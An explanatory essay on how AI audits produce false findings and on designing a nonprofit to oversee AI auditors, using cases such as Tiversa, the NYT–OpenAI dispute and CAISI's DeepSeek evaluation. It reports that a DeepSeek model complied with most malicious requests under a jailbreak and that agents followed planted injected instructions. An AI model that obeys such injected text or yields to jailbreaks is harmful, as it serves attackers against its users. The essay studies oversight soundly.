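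Current and former employees of AI companies asked for this kind of protection in a 2024 open letter. Computer Weekly reported that they wanted a way to raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation, and said that until one existed, staff should be free to go to the public. California's 2025 law on frontier AI now protects some employees who work on the most serious risks, and requires large developers to have an anonymous internal channel. An outside auditor could run a similar channel cheaply. But many employees know only their own part of the work, and those with valuable shares in the company may keep quiet, so an auditor can't treat silence as a sign that nothing is wrong.

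## How can an audit be made to show a problem that is not there?

An auditor can produce a false finding by inventing evidence, staging a test without disclosing how it was set up, or reporting something true without the context that would show how rare or harmless it is. An honest auditor can also get a false finding by chance, especially after running many tests. The best-documented case of invented evidence comes from data security, where a firm called Tiversa claimed that a leaked file of patient records had spread across the internet. A judge found that Tiversa's chief executive had told an employee to make up the evidence. The original leak was real, however, so the case is harder to judge than a simple fraud.

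### Who gains from a false finding

The auditee usually gains from a false clearance, but several other parties can gain from a false finding. A firm that sells repairs can create demand for them, and a competitor can win the auditee's frightened customers. Someone suing the company can use the finding in court. A campaign group can use it to attract attention and donations, and a government can use it to justify restrictions on a company it dislikes. The auditor may benefit too, because an alarming report gets more publicity and may lead to more work.

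Most rules on auditor independence deal with ties that would make an auditor too lenient toward the company. They would not stop someone who owns no shares in an AI developer from auditing it while advising its main rival or working for lawyers suing it. A standard could require auditors to disclose these ties too. Readers could then see which findings most need a second look, although a tie would not prove a finding wrong.

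Fabrication and missing context call for different checks. In November 1992, the American television programme *Dateline NBC* showed a General Motors pickup truck catching fire in a staged crash. NBC did not tell viewers that the testers had attached small rocket engines to the truck to ignite any leaking fuel. GM sued in February 1993, and NBC apologised on air the next day. The fire was real, and safety experts were debating whether the truck's fuel tanks were dangerous, but the film gave no evidence of how often an ordinary crash would start a fire.

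Checking a record against its original source should show whether someone fabricated it. A genuine record presented without its context will still match the source, so readers also need to know how the testers looked for the problem and how often they failed to find it.

### LabMD and Tiversa

LabMD, a cancer-testing laboratory in Georgia, held data on more than 750,000 patients. Around 2005, someone installed LimeWire, a program for sharing music, on its billing manager's computer. *Opinion of the Commission* (Ramirez, 2016) reports that the manager's whole "My Documents" folder was open to other LimeWire users. Most of its 950 files were music or videos, but one was a 1,718-page report with the names, dates of birth, social security numbers and medical test codes of about 9,300 people.

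Richard Wallace, an analyst at Tiversa, found and downloaded the report in February 2008. Tiversa told LabMD about the leak in May and repeatedly tried to sell it security services. Tiversa later claimed to have evidence that the file had spread to other places on the network. This would have made the leak much more serious, because LabMD could not have retrieved the copies and identity thieves might have had them.

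In 2009 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects American consumers, demanded documents from a Tiversa affiliate and received the file. The FTC opened an inquiry into LabMD and in August 2013 accused the laboratory of failing to protect patients' data. LabMD stopped testing samples in January 2014.

The case went before Michael Chappell, an administrative law judge at the FTC. Wallace, who no longer worked for Tiversa, testified in May 2015. Based on this testimony, Chappell found that Robert Boback, Tiversa's chief executive, had told Wallace to create false information after a meeting with FTC staff in autumn 2009. The information was meant to show that people could download the file from several places on the internet. Chappell found that Boback's testimony was not credible and that the list of locations was unreliable.

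Boback took a different view of Wallace's testimony. He told Dissent, a pseudonymous blogger who covers data breaches, that he thought the FTC had declined to rebut Wallace "because he paved the way for their victory" (Dissent, 2015, *FTC passes on presenting a rebuttal witness in FTC v. LabMD*). Wallace had indeed confirmed under oath that he got the file from LabMD's computer with ordinary file-sharing software.

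Chappell dismissed the case in November 2015. According to the FTC, the judge held that its lawyers had proved at best a "possibility" of harm to patients. They had not shown that anyone except Tiversa had downloaded the file, and Tiversa had given it only to an academic researcher and the FTC.

The FTC's commissioners reversed this decision in July 2016. Ramirez, who chaired the FTC and wrote its opinion, agreed that Boback's claim about the file spreading was false. But the commissioners held that LabMD had left the records open to millions of LimeWire users for 11 months and that its security was unreasonable. At least six employees had used "labmd" as their password. A security firm that LabMD hired in 2010 had found urgent or critical weaknesses on four of the seven servers it tested. LabMD argued that the commissioners had prejudged the case, because the FTC had brought it and was now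 hearing the appeal. The commissioners rejected this argument.

In June 2018, a federal appeals court threw out an FTC order that required LabMD to overhaul its data security. The court found that the order contained "precious little about how this is to be accomplished" (quoted in Bloomberg Law, *In Bellwether Data Security Case, 11th Cir. Rejects FTC Order*, 2018). It assumed for the sake of argument that LabMD's security had been unfair to consumers, so it never settled that question (Justia, *LabMD, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission*, 2018). The order failed because it lacked a definite criterion, and the lack of one is also the main gap in AI audits.

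By then, LabMD had less than $5,000 in cash and owed $1 million for ending its lease early, according to an earlier court's finding cited in *LABMD, INC. v. TIVERSA HOLDING CORP. et al* (Kelly, 2020), a ruling in one of the later lawsuits. LabMD blames its financial state on the cost of the FTC's investigation and litigation. But it had admitted that its billing manager exposed the file, so it might have faced an investigation even if Tiversa had told the whole truth.

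Other accusations in the affair remain unproven. LabMD alleged that Tiversa stole the file as part of a shakedown, but the commissioners found no sign that Tiversa had obtained it illegally. They also found no basis for the suggestion that FTC staff had asked for false evidence or knew about it, although they were judging their own agency. In March 2016 the FBI raided Tiversa's headquarters. *More details emerge on DOJ probe of Tiversa* (Dissent, 2016) cites a Reuters report that agents were investigating whether Tiversa had given the government false information about other companies that declined its services. *Feds raid 'extortionist' IT security biz Tiversa, CEO put on leave* (The Register, 2016) adds that Tiversa put Boback on leave and dropped a defamation suit against two people who had accused it of extortion. Neither the raid nor the judge's finding about one file proves a wider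 scheme.

Tiversa's claim that the file had spread was false, and only Tiversa could vouch for it. The original leak was easy to confirm, because LabMD searched its own computers and found LimeWire. To confirm the spread, an investigator would have had to find the file on another computer or examine the original download records. An AI auditor who receives a damaging tip from a security firm should check each claim separately, even if the first one turns out to be true.

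### ChatGPT and the *New York Times*

Most disputed findings are based on real evidence. In December 2023 the *New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft for training AI models on its articles without permission. Its complaint included 100 examples in which GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, reproduced long passages almost word for word.

OpenAI replied that the *Times* had "intentionally manipulated prompts", often by pasting in long excerpts of the articles it wanted the model to continue. In February 2024 it told the court that the *Times* had paid someone to "hack" its products and had needed tens of thousands of attempts to get its results. The *Times* called the hacking claim false. It said it had only typed in the opening words or sentences of its articles to find out whether OpenAI had copied its work.

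Both sides could be right, because they were arguing about different claims. The number of attempts the newspaper made hardly matters to whether the model has memorised some articles, because a model cannot reproduce the next 300 words of an article it has not memorised, however cleverly someone asks. The number matters a great deal to whether people use ChatGPT to read the *Times* without paying, since few readers would try thousands of times to get one article.

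A judge let the main copyright claims proceed in April 2025. In January 2026 the same judge upheld an order for OpenAI to hand over 20 million anonymised ChatGPT conversations, but the court had not yet decided whether OpenAI broke the law. OpenAI had objected that 99.99% of the conversations had nothing to do with the case. The remaining 0.01% would still be 2,000 conversations, which would be much better evidence of ordinary use than examples the newspaper produced itself.

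### X and Media Matters

In November 2023 Media Matters, a left-leaning group that monitors the American media, published screenshots of advertisements for Apple, IBM and other brands next to pro-Nazi posts on X, Elon Musk's social network. Several large advertisers left X. They may also have been reacting to Musk, who had endorsed an antisemitic post the day before the screenshots came out.

X sued Media Matters within days. It said Media Matters had used an account that followed only extremists and big advertisers, then kept refreshing the page until ads appeared next to extremist posts. According to X, fewer than 50 of the 5.5 billion ads it displayed that day appeared next to the posts in the article, and Media Matters was the only user who saw some of the pairings.

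Media Matters stands by the article, and X accepts that the pairings appeared. Linda Yaccarino, X's chief executive at the time, had said that brands were "protected from the risk of being next to" hateful posts. A few counterexamples can disprove such an absolute promise without showing that the problem was common.

X's figure is also weak because it compares all the advertisements on the site with only those next to a handful of extremist posts that Media Matters found. Advertisements may have appeared next to many other extremist posts, so the true rate could be much higher than one in 110 million. An auditor could estimate it by drawing a random sample of ordinary users' pages and counting how many of the advertisements appear next to extremist posts.

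The lawsuit has mostly been about procedure. In July 2025 an appeals court told the Texas judge to reconsider whether the case belonged in California, according to Bloomberg Law's *X Corp. Will Again Face Media Matters’ Texas to California Bid* (2025). The case was still in Texas in April 2026, when the court ordered Media Matters to hand over lists of its employees and information about its editorial process, according to *Judge Orders Media Matters To Give X Its Employee Lists* (Brewer, 2026). X has also sued in Ireland and Singapore, and in December 2025 another appeals court allowed those cases to continue. Bloomberg Law's *X Can Proceed With International Lawsuits Against Media Matters* (2025) reports that Media Matters says it has spent millions of dollars fighting X in court.

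The Texas attorney general and the FTC have also investigated Media Matters. Media Matters won a case over the Texas investigation, and it quotes the appeals court as calling its reporting "quintessential First Amendment activities". It is in court against the FTC, with support from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU of D.C., *Media Matters for America v. Federal Trade Commission*, 2026). These cases concern the right to publish and do not settle whether the article gave readers a fair idea of what X's advertisers faced.

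### The government's test of DeepSeek

In September 2025 CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, published an evaluation of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. When testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, one of the models complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, while the American models tested complied with 8%. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were also 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow harmful instructions that an attacker had planted in the material they were working with.

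The government had an interest in the result. President Trump's AI plan had told CAISI to examine Chinese models for Communist Party talking points. The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, said the evaluation showed why relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". Critics such as the developer Eric Hartford objected that CAISI had found no spyware or hidden back door, and that it had checked the models for Chinese propaganda but not for American propaganda. They thought the report made ordinary weaknesses look like a threat from an adversary.

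This criticism mostly concerns the framing. The gap between 94% and 8% is too large to be chance, and it is good evidence that this DeepSeek model was easier to misuse in the way CAISI tested. It does not show that DeepSeek meant harm or that a hospital running the model on its own computers would be sending data to China. CAISI downloaded the models and ran them on its own servers. Anyone with enough computing power can do the same and repeat the tests that use public questions, so outsiders can check this evaluation more easily than most tests of American models.

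### What a long search will find

Suppose a model makes a particular dangerous mistake once in every 1,000 requests, on average. An auditor who sends 3,000 requests has about a 95% chance of seeing the mistake at least once (1 − 0.999^3,000). An auditor who wants a frightening screenshot can therefore almost certainly get one by trying enough times.

A screenshot of a model's mistake looks the same whether the model makes that mistake rarely or in half of all requests. Readers can tell the difference only if the auditor also publishes the number of attempts. If the model failed once in 3,000 attempts, the true rate is probably below 0.2%, but one failure in two attempts gives almost no idea of the rate, except that it is unlikely to be tiny.

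An auditor can also show a false problem by running many tests and reporting only the alarming results. Auditors often treat a result as significant if chance alone would produce it no more than 5% of the time. Suppose a chatbot gives equally good medical advice to 20 groups of patients, and an auditor tests whether each group gets worse advice. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 64% (1 − 0.95^20). The auditor could then publish one false alarm and leave out the other 19 results.

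Even an honest auditor can report a problem that is not there. The auditor may try several ways of wording the questions, scoring the answers and grouping the patients, and remember only the combination that seemed to reveal something. The auditor has then run many more tests than they realise.

One simple correction is to demand stronger evidence from each test. With 20 tests and a limit of 0.25% each, the overall chance of a false alarm falls to about 5%, but the auditor is more likely to miss real bias, particularly in small groups. The other is to keep the 5% limit for the first round and repeat any test that raises an alarm, using new questions. On average, 20 tests of a fair chatbot produce one false alarm in the first round, and only one in 20 of those would recur in the second. Repeating tests takes more work than changing the limit, but it misses fewer real problems.

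### When a rare failure still matters

A company that says "it took them 3,000 attempts" has not rebutted the finding if an attacker can also make 3,000 attempts. Software can send that many requests overnight. An attacker also learns from each refusal and needs only one success, so the chance of getting through may be higher than 95%.

If the company blocks an account after 10 suspicious requests, each account has only about a 1% chance of success, and the attacker needs 300 accounts to make 3,000 attempts. An auditor whose special access is never blocked would overstate the danger of the public product by leaving out this defence. The same result would be accurate for a model whose weights the company publishes, because nobody can block someone who runs the model on their own computer.

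Rare failures also add up when many people use a product. If a chatbot fails once in 1,000 relevant requests and answers 10 million of them a day, it will fail 10,000 times a day even if nobody attacks it. Whether that is acceptable depends on the harm, since a wrong drug dose is far more serious than a clumsy summary.

An audit report should therefore give separate rates for ordinary use and deliberate attack when both matter. It should also describe the attack, including how many attempts the tester made, what the tester knew and which defences were switched off. The *Times* and Media Matters disputes might have been much shorter if both sides had published such figures at the start.

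### Remedies

Registering tests in advance helps prevent selective reporting as well as concealment, if the plan includes the number of attempts. An auditor who finds a serious danger in an unplanned test should report it as provisional until a new test confirms it.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to protect "ecological validity", meaning that a test should resemble the conditions its results are meant to describe. To test ordinary use, an auditor could copy the style and length of a random sample of real conversations, with names removed. Experienced attackers should design the tests of resistance to attack, because a random sample of customers would make almost any system look secure.

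A right of reply catches errors that outsiders can't see. A company might point out that the auditor used an old version of the model, or that a supposed data leak came from a dummy file. The company should get the evidence as well as the conclusion, and perhaps two weeks to check it. The auditor should make the final decision and publish the company's reply next to the finding. If the danger is urgent, such as a flaw that criminals are already using, the auditor should warn the people at risk straight away.

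When the two sides disagree about the facts, having a second auditor redo the audit is better than a reply. The second auditor should write new questions and mark the answers without knowing the first result. Reusing the original questions would reveal a typing error or an invented score, but would also repeat any flaw in them.

Penalties are harder to design. In American defamation cases where the "actual malice" rule applies, a company must show that the speaker knew a statement was false or had serious doubts about it. The rule protects honest mistakes and some careless ones. Virginia Defamation Lawyer's *Mistakes Are Not Malice* (2026) describes an August 2026 ruling in a suit that Pecos River Talc brought against doctors over research on mesothelioma, a cancer linked to asbestos. The doctors often testify for people suing over asbestos, so they may have had an interest in the result.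 The company still lost, because poor research alone does not prove that the researchers doubted their claims.

LabMD lost for the same reason. In May 2026 a judge dismissed the last of its defamation claims against Tiversa, according to Law360's *LABMD, INC. v. TIVERSA HOLDING CORP. et al*. Those claims concerned later statements that the file had been "exposed" or "leaked", not the invented evidence that it had spread. Kelly records that the court had already dismissed LabMD's fraud claim in the same suit and lists ten related lawsuits that LabMD or its owner had brought. LabMD's conduct did not help its defamation case, in which the court held it in contempt in 2021 for refusing to pay Tiversa's legal fees after its own misconduct.

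Lawsuits are a poor way to correct false findings. A company with a good complaint may be in court for a decade and get nothing, while a rich company with a weak complaint can make an accurate critic spend millions. An oversight body could respond more quickly and in proportion. It could read the auditor's files, order a correction as prominent as the original finding, and suspend or remove an auditor who invented evidence. Brundage and colleagues also propose legal protection for auditors who act in good faith, if they follow established good practice. An auditor who disclosed every attempt would then be much better protected than one who published a single screenshot.

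### The trade-off between the two errors

Even a fairly good audit will raise many false alarms if most systems are safe. Suppose 50 of 1,000 AI systems are unsafe, and an audit flags 80% of the unsafe systems and 10% of the safe ones. It will flag 40 unsafe systems and 95 of the 950 safe ones, so only about 30% of the flagged systems are unsafe.

The audit is still useful. An alarm raises the chance that a system is unsafe from 5% to 30%, which is a good reason to look more closely. But it would be a mistake to ban all 135 systems, since most of them are safe. The share of correct alarms also depends on which systems the auditors examine. If they examined a riskier group in which 20% were unsafe, the same audit's alarms would be correct about 67% of the time.

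Penalties can change how much evidence an auditor wants before reporting a problem. The first row below uses the figures above, and the other two are invented to show how auditors might respond.

| What auditors fear | Unsafe systems caught, out of 50 | Unsafe systems cleared | Safe systems wrongly flagged, out of 950 | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both errors equally | 40 | 10 | 95 | 30% |
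| Mostly the penalty for false findings | 25 | 25 | 19 | 57% |
| Mostly the penalty for false clearance | 48 | 2 | 285 | 14% |

An auditor who could lose a licence over one false finding will not report problems they are unsure about. The problems they do report are more likely to be real, but more than twice as many unsafe systems pass. An auditor who fears only clearing an unsafe system will flag nearly everything suspicious, and customers may start to ignore the warnings. Auditors can reduce both errors at once only by getting better evidence, for example through deeper access or more careful tests.

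A second opinion involves the same trade-off. Suppose a second team, with the same error rates but independent mistakes, re-examines all 135 flagged systems. It would confirm about 32 of the 40 correct alarms and about 10 of the 95 false ones, so roughly 77% of the confirmed alarms would be right. But it would also wrongly clear 8 more unsafe systems, so a system on which the two teams disagree should get a deeper examination rather than pass. Two teams that use the same flawed test will share many of their mistakes, so the real improvement would be smaller.

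Oversight bodies tend to learn about false clearances more than false findings of a problem. A false clearance may be discovered when a product hurts someone, but after a false finding the company may withdraw the product, so nobody learns that it was safe. Inspectors at the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board mainly look for audit opinions that lack enough evidence. Auditors gave more adverse opinions after the inspectors criticised them, and some of those opinions may have been wrong. An oversight body for AI should examine a sample of audits that reported problems as well as a sample of those that reported none.

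Penalties should depend on how the auditor worked, since a careful auditor will sometimes be wrong. An auditor who reported one failure in 3,000 attempts, described the conditions and kept the records should not lose a licence if the failure later proves to be a fault in the test equipment. An auditor who hid the other 2,999 attempts should be penalised even if the failure was real.

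## How would a PCAOB-style nonprofit for AI work?

A PCAOB-style nonprofit for AI would write the rules for auditors, accredit audit firms, inspect their finished audits and expel firms that do bad work. It would not test AI models or decide which ones a company may release. Two prominent plans from 2026, by the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic, deal mostly with AI companies and much less with their auditors. Participation could be voluntary at first, but without a law the nonprofit could not require companies to hire accredited auditors or require auditors to open their files.

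### Where the idea comes from

A year after Raji first proposed an oversight board, *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) compared 13 existing audit systems in fields as different as organic food and nursing homes. Every system in which companies chose and paid their own outside auditors required some form of accreditation.

They also collected evidence on how audits and inspections go wrong. Car owners who can choose their emissions testing station tend to choose lenient ones. In a study of almost 17,000 supplier audits, inspectors were more lenient with suppliers they had inspected before. Honest inspectors can also be inconsistent. Food safety inspectors who saw the same conditions disagreed 60% of the time about how to apply the health code. In a randomised trial, training and peer review made them more accurate and consistent.

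Raji and colleagues proposed a board that would set standards for AI auditors and discipline those who broke them. It could be part of a public agency or a separate institution. They preferred accreditation by a professional organisation to a government licence, because licences tend to reduce the number of people who can do the work. Several studies of accountants and dentists had found that stricter licensing did not improve quality. Raji and colleagues deliberately left open whether the board should have a basis in law.

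*The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2024) argues for a permanent board for a different reason: any fixed standard will soon be out of date. In less than a year, OpenAI moved ChatGPT from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 and added the ability to read and produce images. In early 2023, outside developers released AutoGPT, a program that used a language model to carry out multi-step plans. Nobody had tested the model for that use, because people had assumed it could only produce text.

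Manheim and colleagues think that adding more fixed standards does harm, because companies end up with many inconsistent rules that they can ignore. They want a board that, like the FASB in accounting, mostly gives guidance and answers new questions as they come up.

A permanent board can still be slow. The PCAOB took two decades to replace some of its stopgap standards, and the need for SEC approval explains little of the delay. The PCAOB proposed one replacement, AS 1000, in March 2023 and adopted it in May 2024, and the SEC approved it about three months later. An AI board would need a deadline for answering auditors' questions, or its guidance could go out of date as quickly as a fixed standard.

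The January 2026 proposal by Brundage and colleagues is the closest to the PCAOB. They want policymakers to create a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" that would accredit auditors, check their work, and fine them or refer serious cases to the authorities. A government would have the final say over its standards. The nonprofit could pay more than the government does, which would help it compete with AI companies for staff. The proposal leaves many details open, including some hard choices.

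### Who appoints the board

Brundage and colleagues suggest giving several governments the power to appoint and remove board members, so that no single government controls the body. They also want many members from outside the AI and auditing industries.

If the AI body could fine American auditors, the Supreme Court's 2010 ruling on the PCAOB would probably prevent foreign governments from choosing the people who impose the fines.

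Two other American nonprofits have boards that the government does not appoint. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) writes and enforces rules for stockbrokers. Its members fund it through fees and the SEC oversees it, according to Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026). The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) sets standards for keeping the electricity grid running. A federal agency must approve each organization's rules before they become binding.

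One body can also serve several governments, as NERC does in the United States and much of Canada. The American energy regulator approves NERC's standards for the United States, and Canadian provinces decide separately what applies in their territory. An AI nonprofit could write one auditing standard and let the United States, Britain and the European Union each adopt or reject it. Allied governments could have seats on the committee that drafts the standard, but no vote on punishing American firms.

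### Who pays for the oversight body

The PCAOB collects a compulsory fee, FINRA charges the brokers it oversees, and electricity users fund NERC through their utilities. Brundage and colleagues say only that the AI body should have diverse sources of funding.

Because there are so few AI companies, this body would be expensive relative to the audits it oversees. Suppose it has 30 staff who cost $300,000 each, or $9 million a year. If each of the six companies in the White House accord buys one moderate-assurance audit for $1 million, the audits cost only $6 million. But the companies could easily afford the oversight. Split equally, it would cost each of them $1.5 million a year. That is 0.3% of $500 million, the annual AI revenue above which Anthropic's proposal would generally start to regulate a developer.

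The bigger risk is that a company that disliked an inspection report could do serious damage by refusing to pay, since each company would provide a sixth of the budget. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, suggest binding agreements that cover several years of both funding and access to models, so that a company can't quietly withdraw either. They would also keep industry money out of the process of defining "safe". They compare companies that fund their own evaluators to the banks that paid credit-rating agencies to rate their bonds before the 2008 financial crisis.

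A contract would help for a few years, but only a law could make the payment permanent and require it from companies that never signed.

### Who assigns and pays the auditors

American companies still choose and pay their own auditors under the PCAOB, so it offers no precedent for having someone else do so. Raji and colleagues would have a regulator or accreditation body choose the auditor, or have a central fund pay. Brundage and colleagues list other possible payers, including insurers, large business customers and an industry levy. They did not yet recommend any of these, but wanted to see progress on the question by the end of 2026.

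They think insurers deserve particular attention because an insurer loses money if it underestimates a risk. But this gives an insurer a good reason to be accurate only up to the limit of the policy. An insurer that will pay at most $100 million has no financial reason to care whether an accident would cost $1 billion or $100 billion, and the largest accidents are the main reason to audit frontier AI.

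Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) proposes that government agencies rate evaluators on criteria such as the rigour of their public reasoning. In high-stakes cases, the government could then assign highly rated evaluators to developers at random. The framework also suggests pooled funding. Random assignment would take away Anthropic's present freedom to choose its reviewers, so the proposal is not obviously self-serving.

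Random assignment can work even with a small pool of evaluators. If five firms are accredited and three have conflicts of interest, drawing lots between the other two still prevents the AI company from choosing the more lenient one. If the agency rewarded evaluators for the number of problems they reported, it would encourage false findings. It could instead rate them by how well other teams' results agreed with theirs.

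### How it inspects audits

With only a handful of audits a year, the body could read every auditor's files. It could also repeat part of the work in each audit (re-performance), as Brundage and colleagues suggest.

If the second team reached a different answer, the inspectors would have to find out why before blaming anyone. The food inspectors' 60% disagreement is a reason for caution. If careful AI auditors often disagree too, a different answer is weak evidence of bad work. Before it punishes anyone, the body should have several teams independently examine the same evidence to measure how often they disagree.

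The nonprofit would also hold valuable secrets. Nguyen and colleagues warn that a body with early access to every company's models would be among the world's most valuable targets for spies. A body that oversees auditors can limit this danger by having its inspectors read files at the AI company's offices and take away only their own notes. Limiting it is harder for a body that tests the models itself, because it needs access to them.

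### What it may publish

Brundage and colleagues imagine a public website that lists each AI company's safety policies, the rules that apply to it, its lead auditor and the latest audit conclusions. Raji and colleagues similarly propose a register of audits, with summaries available to the public or to people whose requests are approved.

It is less clear how much the body should publish about auditors' mistakes. The PCAOB does not name the clients whose audits fell short, but with six AI companies and perhaps four auditors, readers could usually guess which company was meant. So the AI body might as well name the company and state whether its audit met the standard, while leaving out technical secrets. It would have to make clear that a bad audit does not mean the company's models are dangerous.

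The PCAOB gives firms 12 months to fix quality-control problems in private, which Raji and colleagues see as a useful compromise between secrecy and disclosure. A year is too long for AI, because a firm with a serious weakness could audit several new models before anyone outside heard about it. Two or three months would still give the firm a reason to cooperate.

Manheim and colleagues add that auditors should report dangerous faults even if the company fixes them during the audit. Otherwise a company could rely on the auditor to find its faults, and readers would never learn how unsafe the system was before the audit. They also recommend publishing confidentiality agreements so that readers know what the auditor was not allowed to say.

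For findings that could help an attacker, Nguyen and colleagues propose a public rating, a confidential report to the company and a classified report on the most dangerous details. They want these categories in place before the first such finding, because officials tend to classify more and more when nobody has set a limit.

### How it takes away accreditation

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can withdraw accreditation from a food safety auditor who refuses to show it records, or who certified a supplier later linked to a disease outbreak. Raji and colleagues cite this as a precedent. Refusing to show records would also be a good reason to withdraw an AI auditor's accreditation, because a refusal is easy to prove. Withdrawing it because of an accident could punish a careful auditor for bad luck, so an accident should lead to an inspection of the auditor's work before anyone decides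 on a penalty.

A nonprofit with legal powers may also have to wait for government review before it can expel or fine a firm. In a preliminary ruling in November 2024, a federal appeals court held that FINRA could not expel the brokerage Alpine Securities before the SEC could review the decision. NERC's fines take effect no sooner than 31 days after it notifies the federal energy regulator. An AI body set up this way should expect similar delays.

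The hardest problem is that a threat to expel one of very few auditors may not be believable. In 2005 KPMG admitted that it had helped wealthy clients evade taxes. Federal prosecutors settled for $456 million and a set of reforms instead of putting the firm on trial. Arthur Andersen's collapse had left only four firms that could audit the largest companies, and many observers thought prosecutors were afraid of losing another.

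The AI body would therefore need penalties small enough to use. It could bar the person responsible from auditing, require a second firm to check the auditor's work for a year, or withdraw accreditation in one subject. Brundage and colleagues propose separate endorsements for subjects such as biosecurity and information security, so a firm that mishandled a biosecurity test could keep auditing information security.

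### The plans from Google DeepMind and Anthropic

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (July 2026), Demis Hassabis, who runs the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, proposed a "Standards Body" modelled on FINRA. Companies would give the body their most capable models up to 30 days before release, at first voluntarily. The body would work with federal agencies and national laboratories to test the models for dangerous skills, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and for signs of deception. Once the tests proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before release in the United States.

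AI companies would probably provide most of the money. They would also help design the first tests, although Hassabis wants the nonprofit to develop its own secret tests later. The nonprofit would update the tests perhaps every three months, and could coordinate a slowdown in AI development if the danger became serious enough.

A month earlier, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei had called for regulation modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft. He wants outsiders to test models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk. A government agency could do the testing, or the government could authorise and inspect private organisations to do it.

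| | Nonprofit that oversees auditors | Hassabis's Standards Body | Amodei's aviation-style regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main subject of oversight | Audit firms | AI companies and their models | AI companies and their models |
| Who examines the models | Independent auditors | The body itself, with government laboratories and some outside help | A government agency or authorised private evaluators |
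| Who pays | Several sources, not yet settled | Mostly the AI industry | Government or pooled funding, among other options |
| Power over a release | None | A required test, once the voluntary stage is over | The government can block or deter it |
| Who checks the auditors | The nonprofit | Not specified | The government, if it uses private evaluators |

Hassabis's body would therefore deal directly with the companies it regulates, as FINRA does. Under the plan, auditors would only assist with tests and develop new ones. The plan leaves open who would inspect those auditors and what would disqualify them. It also focuses on models about to be released. A 30-day review would not cover a powerful model that a company used only for its own research, and would probably miss a misleading statement in a risk report.

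Amodei's plan comes closer to overseeing auditors. Under Anthropic's more detailed version, a developer would have to hire a qualified evaluator within six months of the law's passage. The evaluator would see the uncensored risk report and publish a review of it, including any disagreement with the company. The company generally could not restrict what the evaluator published, except to protect confidential information.

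The government could then act if the evaluator was unqualified, had a conflict of interest, or had too little time or access. But the listed penalties fall on the developer, who could be fined or banned from releasing more models. These penalties give the developer a good reason to avoid a bad evaluator, though they offer less protection against an evaluator who deceives both the developer and the public. Anthropic suggests exploring licences for evaluators, and a government that issued them could presumably revoke them.

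Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026) describes Amodei as wanting a federal agency that can block releases from the agency's first day. Anthropic's framework instead offers several designs and allows policymakers to start with a lighter one. In one version, the agency would have to go to court. In another, it could act only on specific violations, such as a missing evaluation or an evaluator's finding of significant risk, and not on its own estimate of a model's danger. Whether the government could intervene would then depend largely on the evaluator's judgement, so it would be more important for someone to check the evaluator.

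A week after Hassabis published his plan for a FINRA-style body, Kahn's *A FINRA for AI?* (2026) reported growing support for it. Nguyen and colleagues cite a Bloomberg report that the White House was reviewing a similar plan. Hassabis hoped the body would be working before the end of the year, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). The accord the White House signed in September did not create such a body.

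### What the Boeing 737 MAX shows about delegation

The FAA could not hire enough specialists to check new aircraft designs by itself, so it authorises some of the manufacturers' employees to do much of the checking on its behalf. Boeing had about 1,500 such employees when it developed the 737 MAX, and an FAA office of about 45 people supervised them.

Two of these aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, a faulty sensor reading caused flight control software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. The safety analysis that Boeing gave the FAA described an early version of the software, which could move part of the tail by 0.6 degrees at a time. Boeing later raised this to 2.5 degrees and made the software work at lower speeds, but key FAA engineers did not know. Boeing admitted in 2021 that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about the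 change. Because of this deception, the manuals for American pilots did not mention MCAS.

Part of the problem was that the people checking the aircraft worked for its manufacturer. In a 2016 Boeing survey published by a congressional investigation, 39% of respondents in this role said they had felt undue pressure. Under Amodei's plan, private evaluators would work for separate organisations, so a manager at the AI company could not hold back their promotion. But if the company chose its evaluator, it could still hire a different one next time.

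Independence alone would not have revealed the change from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. An outside evaluator given the old analysis could have examined it carefully and still approved the wrong design. An oversight body that later read the evaluator's file would have found good work on an obsolete version. Someone auditing an AI model would likewise have to confirm that the company releases the version that was tested.

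The FAA has relied on delegation for decades, and from February 2009 until January 2025 no American passenger airline had a crash that killed more than one person, so the 737 MAX crashes do not show that delegation always fails. Congress kept the system after those crashes, but in December 2020 it required the FAA to approve the individual employees who do the delegated work and prohibited companies from interfering with them. An AI regulator that authorised private evaluators would need similar powers and enough staff to use them.

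### Does the comparison with accounting hold?

Accounting rules apply to thousands of companies, so the people who write them usually can't tailor a rule to one company. With only six AI companies, everyone involved would know which one a proposed rule would hurt. The American nuclear industry is a partly reassuring precedent for overseeing a small industry. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the few dozen companies that ran nuclear plants set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and grades them confidentially. A bad grade can raise a plant's insurance premium. But the institute has the backing of a federal regulator that can close plants, and no American agency has a comparable role in AI audits. The AI body could also cover more companies by overseeing audits of smaller developers and of companies that use AI in areas such as medicine.

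The shortage of auditors is more serious. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January that only a few hundred people worked full-time on outside safety evaluations of frontier AI, including government staff. METR had 21 to 50 employees, and Apollo Research, which mainly tests models for deception, had 15 to 20. If the oversight body hired 30 of these people as inspectors, noticeably fewer would be left to do audits.

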